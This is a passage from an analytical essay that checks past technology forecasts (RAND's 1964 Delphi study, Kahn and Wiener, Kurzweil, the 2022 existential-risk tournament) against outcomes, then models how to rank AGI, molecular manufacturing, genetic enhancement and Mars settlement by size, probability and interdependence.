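| Round | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 1993 | 1982 to 2033 |
| Third | 2000 | 1989 to 2015 |
| Fourth | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 |

The range shrank from 51 years to 20, but the question had also changed. In the second round it was about "chemical control over heredity". By the fourth it was only about whether some defects could feasibly be corrected, even if society did not accept the practice.

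A minority expected this to come later or never. They thought doctors would have to treat the embryo, which was out of reach in the womb, so someone would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the body. Doctors later avoided this problem by treating cells from patients who had already been born. In 2000 a French team reported that it had restored the immune systems of babies with a severe inherited disease by adding a working gene to their cells. By that standard, the panel's median was exactly right. If the standard is an approved treatment that edits the patient's own genes, the date is 2023, when Casgevy was approved.

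### The dates compared with events

| Event | Date in the 1964 study | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| Automatic translation | By 1984 | Rough in the 1990s, good since the 2010s |
| Permanent Moon base | By 1984 | Not yet |
| Fusion power | 1986 | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet |
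| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 2000 to 2023 |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |
| World population of 8 billion | About 2100 | 2022 |

Someone who used these dates to rank technologies in 1964 would have put the Moon base first, the clever machine second and the correction of genes third. The true order was the reverse, on the lenient reading of the genetic item. The ranking depended on the differences between the dates, which were small compared with the errors. Nanotechnology hardly features in the study. The closest item, molecule-sized electronics, did not reach the science panel's final list.

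RAND has judged its own study more favorably. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, writes that many of the predictions came true, citing artificial organs and automated translators. This is a fair assessment of whether the panels foresaw what people would eventually invent, but it doesn't help with a ranking by date, because the panels expected translating machines by 1984.

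Bauman also points out the error in the population forecast, which is surprising because population changes slowly and governments count it. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. If the population had kept growing at 2 percent a year, roughly its rate in the early 1960s, it would have reached 6.4 billion. The experts deliberately forecast less than this, partly because they expected birth control to spread and food to run short. Extending the trend would have been more accurate for 2000, but by 2026 it would have given a figure about 2.5 billion too high.

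### When agreement is weak evidence

The space panel agreed most closely about the near future. Gordon and Helmer called its ranges for events within 15 years "remarkably narrow" and attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to follow. The timetable held for a while. Half the answers put worldwide satellite communications between 1967 and 1970, and the satellite organisation Intelsat completed global coverage in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing.

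Then the United States stopped paying for the next steps. The panel members who had expected a Moon base by 1984 were all wrong for the same reason. Fifteen people who have read the same timetable are not much better evidence than one. Agreement means more when people reach the same date by different reasoning, so an organiser should ask what each forecast is based on. The same caution applies to AI forecasts that all extrapolate METR's time horizons.

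The weapons panel handled uncertainty about government policy better than the space panel did. Its members gave one date on the assumption that present policy continued and another for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. When they later gave a single date that had to allow for both possibilities, the typical range became about 40 percent wider. The extra width came from not knowing what governments would decide, which the space panel's narrow ranges did not take into account.

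Discussion also narrowed the ranges in other fields. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the final range was typically five eighths as wide as the first. On the question about the IQ machine, the experts became more confident but less accurate. The first version of the question was vague, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". After Gordon and Helmer reworded it, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. One round later it ran from 1984 to 2000, but no machine could take a whole test of that kind by 2000.

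Gordon and Helmer saw several of these problems themselves. They conceded that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Three years later the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge the whole list after the century ended.

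Muehlhauser (2016) describes the scoring for Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts independently marked each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a baffling mistake), with 3 meaning that the innovation hadn't happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. This rule is slightly generous, since a forecast would pass if four experts gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3.

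About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst marks.

| Field | Judged correct |
| --- | --- |
| Computers and communication | About 80% |
| Each of the other eight fields | 50% or less |
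| All 100 forecasts | About 45% |

Those eight fields include aerospace, materials, and biotechnology and agriculture, according to the Bell Labs abstract of Albright's paper. Space settlement, nanotechnology and genetic engineering therefore belong to fields in which no more than half of confident forecasts came true on time.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, and continued to do so. Cheaper technology let more people experiment, which kept the improvement going. He recommends looking for similar trends today.

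A trend alone is not enough to support a forecast. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only large exception. For example, airliners had been getting faster for decades, but most passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s because higher speeds use too much fuel. The trend in electronics lasted because each improvement also made the product cheaper, which brought in the money for the next one. Launch costs and METR's time horizons have both improved quickly, so the question for each is whether customers will keep paying for the next step.

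The 80 percent figure also needs care when applied to AI, because the forecasts that scored best were about connecting people and using computers in business, which did not require machines that could think.

Muehlhauser was more interested in how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. He considered a milder reading, that they merely thought each innovation had a good chance. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 are chances of 17 to 83 percent, so they must have given each of the first hundred more than 83 percent. On that reading they were hugely overconfident.

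He also gives reasons for caution. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were to make. Many were vague, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and the judges disagreed most about those. Kahn and Wiener insisted elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with their list of "very likely" innovations.

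### Scoring individual futurists

Ray Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86 percent of his predictions have been correct. The number comes from a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were supposedly right and 12 more were off by only a year or two. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the list behind a popular version of the claim and found that 7 percent were correct.

Other reviewers used panels of volunteers. *Call for volunteers assessing Kurzweil 2019* describes the record of the predictions about 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as decent, but much worse than Kurzweil's own evaluation. The predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers judged 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide about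 the rest. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, including one of phone calls so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

Scores can differ widely because reviewers count differently. If a prediction has five independent parts and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, all five will be right only about a third of the time. A reviewer who requires every part to be right will fail most such predictions, while one who accepts the general idea will pass them. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* adds that unclear writing lowers a forecaster's score, because readers who misunderstand a prediction will usually test a claim that turned out to be false. But these effects can't explain most of the gap between 86 percent and the 24 percent of predictions that the volunteers considered at least weakly true.

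In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for a gain of more than a year every year to 2029, 18 years later than he first forecast.

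Luu reviewed other futurists on Wikipedia's list and found a poor record for all of them. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 percent accurate. Most of Gerard O'Neill's predictions are too far off to judge, but those Luu could judge did badly, as the missed dates for O'Neill's space colonies would suggest. O'Neill had tried to learn from earlier futurists by betting on the fields they had neglected, but he read the evidence for those fields too favourably.

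The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein did better. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) scored the predictions in their non-fiction and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that people would use their phone screens to read documents and look at photographs. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* notes that Clarke was right roughly as often as Asimov, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and that Heinlein was right about 35 percent of the time.

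Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, presents Luu's essay as a reply to Karnofsky and to Leech's group. The two sides assessed different people's predictions, and Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a fine or bad record. A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 percent, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold claims, so his score is not evidence that he could predict the date of a Mars landing.

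Luu's most useful finding is that the futurists who did badly applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only slightly, and rarely studied their own mistakes. Those who did better knew a field in detail. Luu says he picked the better forecasters from memory, so the contrast may be overstated. It would still be a reason to doubt any one person's ranking of all four technologies, since hardly anyone knows rockets, embryos, surface chemistry and machine learning in detail.

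### The 2022 tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Four questions were about how well AI would do on tests, and the table gives the average probabilities forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes.

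| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The four misses are not independent, because much the same advance in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who failed to foresee that advance was bound to miss several questions at once.

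Forecasters instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Developers of large plants need sites, permits and buyers, as would the builders of a Moon base or a molecular factory, whereas a company can improve a language model and release it within months.

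Over all the resolved questions, both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. These two simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but did not beat extending the trend.

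The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. They found almost no relation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so the results can't settle the dispute between superforecasters and AI specialists.

A later survey of 421 people, mostly junior and mostly expecting very fast progress, did better over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the best score in 2025 was 40.7. Their forecasts were too high for fixing software bugs (88 percent, against an actual 80.9) and too low for cybersecurity contests (62, against 82). They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.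 The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the error.

In this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate short-range forecasts. As in the tournament, short-range accuracy did not show who was right about the long run.

### How wide the dates should be

The direction of the error depends on the field. Forecasts about space were accurate while a government was paying for the next step, and decades too early after that. In genetics, the first laboratory successes came roughly when RAND's panel expected, but treatments that reach many patients took much longer. Forecasts about thinking machines were far too early in the 1960s, and by 1999 disappointment had led Dyson to drop AI from his list. The 2022 forecasters then expected AI advances later than they came. Correcting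 every AI date in one direction would therefore be a mistake, but moving space dates later would usually have made them more accurate.

Overconfidence is common to all the fields. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of their experts' answers typically ran from two thirds to five thirds of the median wait, or from 24 to 60 years for an event expected in 36. Six of the events in the comparison above came with such a range. If the ranges had been wide enough, about three of the events should have fallen inside them. Only satellites and the correction of genes did, while the ranges for fusion, weather control, immunisation and the IQ machine all ended too early. Six events chosen for their importance are not a fair sample, but Albright's 45 percent also suggests overconfidence.

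Today's range for AGI is only slightly wider than RAND's ranges were, relative to the wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, 24 years away. With RAND's proportions, the middle half of their forecasts would fall between 2042 and 2066. Their actual range was 2039 to 2065.

A better rule of thumb is to expect a wait between a third of the forecast and three times as long. Most of the events forecast in 1964 fit this range so far. The IQ machine took a little over twice as long as the panel expected, and the population reached 8 billion in less than half the time. The Moon base still doesn't exist after more than three times the forecast wait, so even this range may be too narrow.

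| Milestone | Year of forecast | Median | A third to three times the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First people on Mars | 2025 | 2044 | 2031 to 2082 |
| First birth from a lab-grown egg or sperm | 2024 | About 2035 | 2028 to 2057 |
| Factory that meets Snodin's thresholds, if possible | 2022 | 2110 | 2051 to 2286 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 2034 to 2098 |

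The forecast ranges for a Mars landing and AGI overlap for almost half a century, so the six years between their medians are almost no evidence about which will come first. Each field's record is better evidence. Forecast dates in space have usually slipped, while recent ones for AI have usually moved earlier, so AGI is more likely than not to arrive before anyone lands on Mars, even though its median is later.

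## Combining size, date and dependence

AGI will probably arrive before anyone lands on Mars, but the first technology to arrive may not matter most. A ranking has to combine the size of each effect with the chance that it occurs within the period being considered, and account for technologies that help one another. Changing invented numbers one at a time makes it easy to see how each affects the ranking.

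### How the time limit reverses an order

This example gives a value of 1 to an invention at Level 8 of Silver's scale, the level of electricity. Imaginary technology X is at Level 9 and has a value of 10, while imaginary technology Y is at Level 10 and has a value of 100. Their chances are also made up.

| Technology | Size | Chance by 2040 | Size × chance, 2040 | Chance by 2100 | Size × chance, 2100 |
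| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 40% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Y | 100 | 1% | 1 | 30% | 30 |

X leads Y by 4 to 1 in a ranking that ends at 2040, but Y leads X by 30 to 6 in one that ends at 2100. Two people who agree on every size and probability could therefore publish opposite rankings because they chose different end dates. If both probabilities rise linearly between 2040 and 2100, Y overtakes X around 2047.

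Nobody knows whether each level should count for ten times the one below, but the exact factor hardly affects which technology leads here. X leads for 2040 unless the factor is more than 40, and Y leads for 2100 as long as it is more than 2.

The table slightly overstates Y's lead because it counts a technology that arrives in 2099 as much as one that arrives in 2041. If we instead count expected years of use between 2040 and 2100, X gets 30 years and Y about 9. Multiplying these years by size reduces Y's lead from 5:1 to about 3:1.

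### When one technology helps to bring about another

Now suppose that Y has a 45 percent chance by 2100 if X arrives and only 7.5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is still 30 percent (60% × 45% + 40% × 7.5%). Without X, Y would be worth 7.5 units instead of 30, so 22.5 of Y's units depend on X. Crediting those units to X puts X ahead of Y, 28.5 to 7.5.

| Rule for the 22.5 shared units | X | Y | Total |
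| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y keeps them | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| X gets them | 28.5 | 7.5 | 36 |
| X and Y share them equally | 17.25 | 18.75 | 36 |
| Both get them | 28.5 | 30 | 58.5 |

The last row counts the shared units twice. The world would lose 28.5 units without X and 30 without Y, but both losses include the shared units. Adding the two losses therefore gives 58.5 units, more than the 36 in the world.

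The shared units need both technologies, so the facts don't settle how to divide the credit for them. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. X adds 6 units if it joins first and 28.5 if it joins second, for an average of 17.25. With two contributors, the rule therefore splits the shared units equally. The credits always add up to the total, but they depend on which contributors are counted. If the shared units also needed cheap electricity, each of the three contributors would get 7.5 of them, and X's total would fall to 13.5.

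Choosing a rule for a particular decision makes more sense. A government deciding whether to stop X should use 28.5 units, the expected loss. If X has already arrived, a government deciding whether to stop Y should use 45 units, since Y's chance is now 45 percent. Neither number measures what share of the credit X or Y deserves.

In his answer to the Edge question, reprinted in IEET's *Bostrom, de Grey, Rushkoff answer Edge's Big Question for 2009* (2009), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey named AI, molecular machines and anti-ageing medicine. He expected each to speed up the other two and concluded that any of them could be "the one". If he is right that each would speed up the others, a supporter of any of the three could put it first by choosing a suitable ranking rule.

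The calculation also assumes that X *causes* the difference between 45 and 7.5 percent. Peace and prosperity might make both technologies more likely. If so, part of the difference would remain even if someone stopped X. If X causes only half of it, X gets 11.25 of the shared units and Y leads again, by 18.75 to 17.25. Survey estimates of how likely Y is with and without X can't separate the two explanations.

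When one technology speeds up another, the share of the benefit credited to it also shrinks as the cutoff date moves later. If AI brings molecular factories forward from 2070 to 2050 and their yearly benefit is constant, AI is responsible for 40 percent of the benefit up to 2100 but only 13 percent up to 2200.

### Claims that AI will speed up the other fields

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology people can now foresee. His examples include molecular manufacturing, space travel and an end to ageing, which cover much of what the other three fields promise. On this view, nearly all the shared credit could go to AI. But he was writing about minds far better than the best human ones, whereas AGI only has to match skilled professionals.

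The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, imagined the fastest version. Once a very fast AI could work out how proteins fold, it might design simple protein machines, order the parts by courier and have the beginnings of molecular nanotechnology in about a week. He stressed that he had invented the scenario. AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem, but years later nobody has built a molecular factory. This suggests that folding was a smaller part of the job than the scenario implies, though it isn't a fair test because AlphaFold can't plan or run a project.

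MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the most detailed argument. They think AI that can replace human researchers will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their simple model is

rate of progress = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. Doubling the effort raises the rate by only 68 percent, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Dividing by a power of A allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in this model gives progress of 1.25 percent a year.

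For progress to run ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40 percent a year because new ideas keep getting harder to find, reaching about 620 times its starting level after a decade. In a scenario labelled conservative, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In the model, that growth produces more than 300 years' worth of ordinary progress.

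AI researchers are less sure about the speed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents considered technological progress after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of dramatically faster progress within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The medians were the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In a ranking that stops at 2100, whether the change takes two years or thirty could determine whether the other technologies count.

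### Experiments, factories and children

The model's margin is so large that its result hardly depends on how fast AI grows. It depends much more on whether thinking can replace experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking 70 percent of the weight in research and give physical work and equipment the other 30 percent, which is roughly how research budgets divide between wages and other costs. They then raise the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth in their conservative projection.

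That correction assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though with diminishing returns. If research instead needs the two in fixed proportions, making all the thinking free can raise total effort only 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). By their formula, progress would then be about two and a half times as fast, so a decade would bring 25 years of progress rather than a hundred. The real figure is probably between these two, because better design can replace some experiments but not all.

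They also describe a version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which experiments that must be done one after another make up a growing share of the remaining work. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that this version no longer clearly produces a century of progress in a decade.

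They mainly reply that AI could choose experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold is their best example. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures it predicted in one year, though a prediction leaves out some of what an experiment reveals. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged.

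This last reply is reasonable for a claim about technology as a whole, but it doesn't help much in ranking four technologies. A century of progress in mathematics, for example, wouldn't put a town on Mars. Each field needs its own estimate, starting with the waiting time that AI can't remove.

| Milestone | Wait built into the milestone |
| --- | --- |
| Molecular factory | 3 days to make its own weight |
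| Genetic enhancement | About 11 years, from conception to a test at age ten |
| Self-sustaining settlement on Mars | Almost 11 years without cargo |

Genetic enhancement affects the economy only after the selected children grow up. On the timetable used earlier, they are born from 2045 and start work around 2070. Counting from 2027, that is 18 years of research and testing followed by 25 years of growing up. If AI made the research and testing ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 43 years to about 27. If ten of the 18 years were needed to check whether earlier children stayed healthy, and AI could speed up only the other eight, the total would fall to about 36.

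AI could shorten the wait for nanotechnology the most. Snodin judged that 35 years of work had achieved perhaps a tenth of the progress needed to build a molecular factory, which leaves 315 years at the same pace. If AI made all the remaining work ten times as fast, it would take about 32 years. But if half of the 315 years is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the remaining work would still take more than 170 years.

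Recent results suggest that AI is speeding up research unevenly. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, at least where the work is easy to check. Laboratory work is still slow. In 2025 the Oregon team had to grow embryos for days to find out whether the chromosomes were normal, and in 2026 CBN was still placing carbon atoms one pair at a time. An AI could run a thousand microscopes day and night, but the microscopes would have to be built first. None of these results test what AGI could do, and there is still little independent evidence on how much AI speeds up physical research.

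Factories take time as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a power station or an advanced factory usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. In one of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them do, so the number doubles about every two and a half years and grows 16-fold in a decade. That growth is enormous by historical standards but slow compared with software. They calculate that early growth could be faster if construction time were not the limit, because a $100,000 robot might earn about $200,000 a year, enough to pay for another in six months. They think growth could eventually become faster still, since fruit flies can double their combined mass in less than a week.

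Regulatory procedure can cause delays even in an emergency. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, partly because its rules required at least 15 days' public notice. US law would have to change before the agency could hold such a meeting on creating a gene-edited baby.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a country that waived its permit requirements could soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel pressure to follow. This is plausible for factories, where the rewards come within years, but much less convincing for embryos, because a government that relaxed its laws would wait a generation for the benefit.

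### Other kinds of dependence

Dyson thought that settling space depended on advances in biology. According to File 770, he told the 2013 symposium that cheap uncrewed missions would come over the following fifty years, but cheap crewed ones only late in the century, because people would need new biotechnology to live where they landed. He expected biologists to sequence every species on Earth within about 20 years and then design a set of species for each destination. A "Noah's Ark egg" would carry them there, and plants that grow their own greenhouses would come out first.

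The oxygen shortage at Biosphere 2 supports Dyson's view that living in space depends on advances in biology. But the rockets needed to get there have become much cheaper without any help from biology. A settlement of a million people probably needs something like Dyson's plants, while a base with regular deliveries does not.

One technology can also make another less likely or less important. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to begin harvesting resources in space and point out that the first ships to other stars would not need to carry living people. Good robots would make it easier to build a town on Mars, but they would remove a reason for anyone to live there. AI could also reduce the value of genetic enhancement. If every worker became 30 percent more productive, output would rise by about 19 percent if labour earned two thirds of all income, but by only about 9 percent if automation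 had halved that share.

### Which technology should come first

People who worry about catastrophe care about the order of arrival itself. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because, if it goes well, it can protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive the dangers of both.

Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology entirely. The total risk is then 10 percent if superintelligence comes first and 19 percent if nanotechnology does. But developing nanotechnology first can be safer if waiting reduces the risk from superintelligence. If nanotechnology carries a risk of only 2 percent, and the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence to 5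 percent, the total risk with nanotechnology first is about 7 percent. These risks are invented, and the result depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk from superintelligence.

Yudkowsky thought that successful AI would help people to handle nanotechnology, but not the reverse. Molecular factories could make enormously powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to control. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises a similar worry about computer chips, that with enough computing power people could build machine intelligence while understanding less about it.

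The same guide discusses brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into a computer. Bostrom thought this might be safer than other AI in some ways, but that researchers who attempted it might produce a different, brain-inspired AI instead. People may therefore fail to develop these technologies in the order they intend.

Bostrom also saw a case for enhancing people first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he called this perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence, because more capable people would oversee the change. Cleverer people would also make faster progress in computer science, so superintelligence would arrive sooner, but he thought this path would still be better on balance.

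Enhancement is probably too slow for this. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. On the timetable used here, the first strongly enhanced adults would start work about 20 years after the panel's median date for AGI. Yudkowsky, who said he would be pleased to be wrong, also feared that working with biology would take too long, that regulators would not approve the experiments, and that even geniuses need years to learn their field.

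Waiting for enhanced people would therefore mean holding back AI for decades. In a later model of Bostrom's, described in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the best delay is usually months or a few years. Success in the model is measured by how long people can expect to live, and most people now alive would die of old age during a long delay. Someone who gave more weight to future generations would accept a longer delay, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*.

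Order also matters within AI. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive, and recommends that the United States speed up the beneficial and defensive ones. Changing the order within AI is easier than getting one whole field to overtake another, because the same companies can often work on both attack and defence.

### A procedure to repeat

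1. Choose one time limit and a milestone for each technology.
2. Choose one measure of size, and estimate each technology's effect if it reaches its milestone.
3. Estimate the chance that each arrives in time.
4. For each pair, estimate how likely one is with the other and without it, and check that these agree with the overall chance.
5. Multiply size by chance.
6. Choose a rule for shared credit, and check that the credits add up to the total.
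7. Change one input at a time until the order changes, and report how far it had to move.

The fourth step changes some of the estimates used so far. Snodin gave a 4 percent chance of a molecular factory by 2040, assuming that transformative AI was unlikely by then. If we replace his probability of transformative AI with the 50 percent used here for AGI, his estimate rises to about 11 percent. It would rise less if AGI helped less than the transformative AI he had in mind.

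The estimate for space has a similar problem. If the chance of a self-sustaining settlement by 2100 is 7 percent without capable robots and 23 percent with them, an overall figure of 10 percent implies that the robots arrive in time in only about one case in five. If the chance of having them were 85 percent, the same as the chance of AGI by 2100, the overall figure would be about 21 percent. AGI in the 2090s would come too late to build a settlement by 2100, so the right number is somewhere between 10 and 21 percent.

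| Technology | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2100 | Where the chances come from | Rise in output if it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | 50% | 85% | Surveys and forecasting sites, weighted by judgement | 120% |
| Molecular factory | 4 to 11% | 20% | One researcher's guesses, adjusted | 26% |
| Genetic enhancement | 0 | 30% | Three guesses multiplied; the zero follows from the milestone | 2% |
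| Self-sustaining settlement | About 0 | 10 to 21% | Guesses multiplied | No usable figure |

In the last column, the shares of income and output come from published figures, but the gains are guesses: tenfold for AI in half of all labour, tenfold for nanotechnology in manufacturing, and 30 percent for a tenth of workers after genetic enhancement. Experts have rated only AI on Silver's scale, and recent estimates of catastrophic risk cover AI and engineered germs much better than nanotechnology. The probabilities of one technology given another are all guesses, including Snodin's. The rule for assigning credit is a choice, so no source could supply it.

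The seventh step shows how much the guesses matter. For 2100, AGI's expected rise in output is 102 percent (85% × 120%) and the molecular factory's is about 5 percent (20% × 26%). To match AGI, the factory would have to multiply output by about six instead of 1.26. But the importance ratings rise in tenfold steps, so moving nanotechnology up one level would multiply its score by ten.
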